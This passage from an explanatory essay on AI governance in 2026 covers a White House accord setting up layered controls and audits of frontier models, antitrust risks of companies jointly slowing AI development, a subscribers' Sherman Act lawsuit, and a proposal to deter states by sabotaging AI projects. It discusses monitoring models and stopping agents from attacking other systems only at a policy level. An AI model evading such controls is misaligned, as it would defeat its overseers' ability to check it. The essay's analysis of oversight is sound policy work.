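On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, lists the signatories as Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia. The accord calls for four layers of controls and audits:

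1. Internal controls monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, and keep it from breaking into other systems.
2. An internal team checks that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board oversees all this work and receives the reports.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards. The accord contains no penalties and sets no limit on speed, and Gan expected companies to keep racing under it. TechSpot's *Trump unveils voluntary AI safety pact* (2026) adds that companies can apparently choose their own evaluators and keep the findings private.

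Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, reported that Trump called the accord "morally binding" and praised the companies' "tremendous self-policing". Trump's adviser David Sacks said the companies were accepting responsibility for safety. Huang argued that companies earn trust through safety, which implies that good controls are in their own interest. Amodei called the accord only "a start".

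Defenders of self-policing have a point about accidents that hurt the company responsible. OpenAI had its own reasons to stop its agents from attacking other systems, and an independent board committee could make it harder for managers to ignore warnings. Self-policing is much less convincing when a company gains from speed and others bear the danger. Outside audits can raise q, the chance of discovering a breach, but the expected penalty qF remains zero if the penalty F is zero.

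The accord says that turning its measures into law may eventually make sense, so penalties could come later. Existing law may also apply to some broken promises. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US consumer-protection law, has long treated a company's failure to keep its published privacy promises as deception. A false claim about safety audits could lead to the same charge, but a company that audited its models as promised and then trained the next one at full speed would not have broken any promise in the accord.

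### Why joint restraint can look like collusion

Companies that agree among themselves to limit the speed of AI development may violate antitrust law, even if they all sincerely fear a disaster. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust law, forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Competitors who agree to produce less, or to improve their products more slowly, deprive customers of what competition would have given them.

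An agreement between competitors can violate antitrust law even if it is meant to improve safety. The National Society of Professional Engineers barred its members from competing on price, arguing that cheap engineering would lead to unsafe buildings. The Supreme Court rejected this argument in 1978 because companies cannot justify a restraint on competition by claiming that competition itself is harmful. Courts allow many safety standards under the "rule of reason", which weighs a restraint's benefits to competition against its harm. A shared test for dangerous models is therefore easier to defend than an agreement to train them more slowly.

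A company may lawfully slow down on its own, and it may usually consider its rivals' conduct when deciding to do so. Antitrust law therefore allows some cooperation sustained by the threat of retaliation. The contracts and conditional promises that would make such cooperation reliable are much more likely to be illegal.

Expected liability for an agreement lowers R, the payoff from mutual cooperation. In the prisoner's dilemma, a liability of 1 lowers R from 3 to 2, so the penalty needed to deter defection rises from 2 to 3. In the earlier stag hunt, where R was 5 and T was 3, a liability above 2 turns the game into a prisoner's dilemma. Companies that would have kept an agreement out of self-interest would then be tempted to break it.

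### The subscribers' lawsuit

Amodei foresaw the problem in his September essay. He wanted the US government to mediate between the companies or at least "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations", according to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026). Sam Altman welcomed federal safety requirements but said OpenAI could start work without waiting for an antitrust exemption or legislation.

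On 18 September, six days after the essay appeared, four paying AI subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google. Their complaint, *Buist v. Anthropic*, alleges that the companies' agreement was "proposed in public, accepted in public, and confirmed in public". *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) notes that the complaint relies on public statements and press reports, and does not accuse the companies of faking their concern about safety. The plaintiffs treat Amodei's request for a waiver as evidence that the companies knew the legal risk.

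The subscribers do not object to a company slowing down by itself, and they accept that companies may ask the government for regulation or an exemption. *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026) quotes their complaint that the companies want to "substitute collective restraint for individual accountability".

The subscribers argue that paying the same price for a product that improves more slowly is in effect paying more. If a $20 subscription were worth only $18 because of the alleged agreement, the harm would be $2 a month, and the law would triple the damages to $6. *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Sued Over Alleged AI Slowdown* (Levine, 2026) reports that the subscribers concede in their complaint that no effect on products has appeared yet, but claim that the agreement has already changed the companies' incentives. They also want an injunction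 to end the alleged agreement.

They may have difficulty proving an agreement. Musk's "Dario is right" is not obviously a promise to do anything, and the only new commitments on the day of the essay were to let in outside evaluators. The complaint's stronger evidence may be a statement by OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, that OpenAI had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks. It matters whether that work included limits on speed, because companies can cooperate on safety without agreeing to slow down.

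No court has ruled on the claims. As of 3 October, the judge had not certified the case as a class action, and the companies had until mid-October to respond, according to Levine. The first case conference is due on 23 December.

### Should the companies get an exemption?

The companies then asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad exemption that would let them slow down together, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. As the headline suggests, the administration suspected them of trying to keep out competitors. Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield* reports that FTC chair Andrew Ferguson also doubted the sincerity of companies that wanted both more regulation and permission to limit development together. Hanley and Rao (2026) call the request a ruse in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*.

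The main argument for an exemption is that legal uncertainty can prevent useful cooperation even if the companies would eventually win in court. A company that pauses alone may fall behind, but if it coordinates the pause with competitors, it risks triple damages. An exemption could also be narrow. Amodei's original request covered certain safety conversations, which is much less than letting competitors set the speed of the whole industry.

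The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business group, put the question to a panel of antitrust experts for *AI & Antitrust* (2026). Most opposed a formal exemption but thought guidance from the antitrust agencies would help. One pointed to a long history of industries setting anticompetitive standards in the name of safety. Another worried that Congress would write rules that technology soon made obsolete, whereas agencies can easily change their guidance. A third thought developers had shown they could not be trusted to limit the danger, and preferred that the government regulate them in advance.

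One expert went further and objected to letting agencies weigh safety against competition, because that is outside their expertise and could invite companies to use many other social goals as excuses. But at least one was open to a formal exemption for explicit coordination, because they thought competition would gradually erode without clear rules.

Companies can already describe a plan to the Justice Department and ask for a business review letter, in which the department states whether it currently intends to challenge the plan. The department and the FTC are also updating their guidelines on collaboration between competitors, last issued in 2000, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *The Prompt* (2026). In *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, the lawyer Evan Miller argues that existing options leave companies more room to work together than the dispute over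 a waiver suggests.

However, a business review letter does not stop private plaintiffs from suing, so the four subscribers could have brought their case even if the Justice Department had approved the companies' plans. Trump's signature on the accord does not protect the companies either. In *United States v. Socony-Vacuum* (1940), the Supreme Court held that oil companies could not excuse a price-fixing scheme by showing that officials had known of it and approved.

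A law that limited every company's speed would avoid most of the antitrust problem, because companies would be obeying the government instead of a private agreement. It would also bind companies that refused to join such an agreement, and the government could penalize violations. But Trump has rejected calls for new rules on AI, so companies that want a joint limit would have to agree on one themselves, and they could be punished under antitrust law for doing so.

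### Deterrence by sabotage

No regulator can fine a state that defects. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, proposes that states rely on the threat of sabotage. If one state made a bid for dominance through AI, its rivals would disable the project. They could start with covert cyberattacks on a training run and, if necessary, bomb data centres. The paper calls this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction, and argues that it already describes the position of the major powers.

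Unlike ordinary retaliation, sabotage can stop a state before it wins. It could therefore deter a state even if superintelligence would end the game and leave no later chance to retaliate. Suppose a state gets 50 by holding back (R) and 100 by winning unopposed (T), but −10 if a rival destroys its project (P). As with a secret breakout from a pause, the minimum chance of timely sabotage needed to deter the state is (T − R)/(T − P), or about 45%. If winning is worth 1,000 instead, the minimum rises to about 94%.

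The rival must first discover the project. Large data centres are hard to hide, but a dangerous advance may come from better methods, as METR's finding about Anthropic's acceleration suggests. The start of a bid for dominance is also harder to recognise than a missile launch, because the same training run could produce an ordinary product. A state that attacked every suspicious project would often attack one that broke no agreement.

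Detection also has to be fast. Suppose a rival takes six months on average to find and disable a project, and is equally likely to do so in any month. If the project needs 12 months to succeed, the chance of stopping it is about 86%. If it needs only three, the chance falls to 39%, which is too low to deter it even when winning is worth just 100. An essay from the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, argues against deterrence in general, citing the pressure to launch first that also appears in Tan's model.

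The threat must also be credible. Suppose a state would lose 100 if its rival won and 500 if there were a war. If the rival is otherwise certain to win, and sabotage is certain to work, the state should attack as long as the risk of war is below 20%. Early on, when the rival may have only a 30% chance of winning, the limit is 6%. The state therefore has the least reason to carry out the threat early, when it has the most time to act, and it may be too late by the time the danger is clear.

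Covert sabotage may carry less risk of war, but it tends to achieve less. The Stuxnet computer worm, which most analysts attribute to the United States and Israel, wrecked about a thousand Iranian centrifuges around 2010 without starting a war, yet it only delayed the nuclear programme. After Israel bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981, Iraq pursued a bomb in secret and with more resources. An AI project may be even harder to destroy, because the developer can keep copies of a model's weights elsewhere and its researchers would still know how they trained it.

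Hendrycks and colleagues suggest reducing the risk of escalation by telling rivals in advance what would provoke each kind of attack, building data centres away from cities, and making AI projects more transparent. Clear warnings and remote sites would make a limited attack less likely to grow into a war. Transparency is harder to sustain, because a state that expects sabotage has a reason to hide its data centres, spread them out or put them underground. As in Root's model, both sides could also lose from an exchange of attacks.
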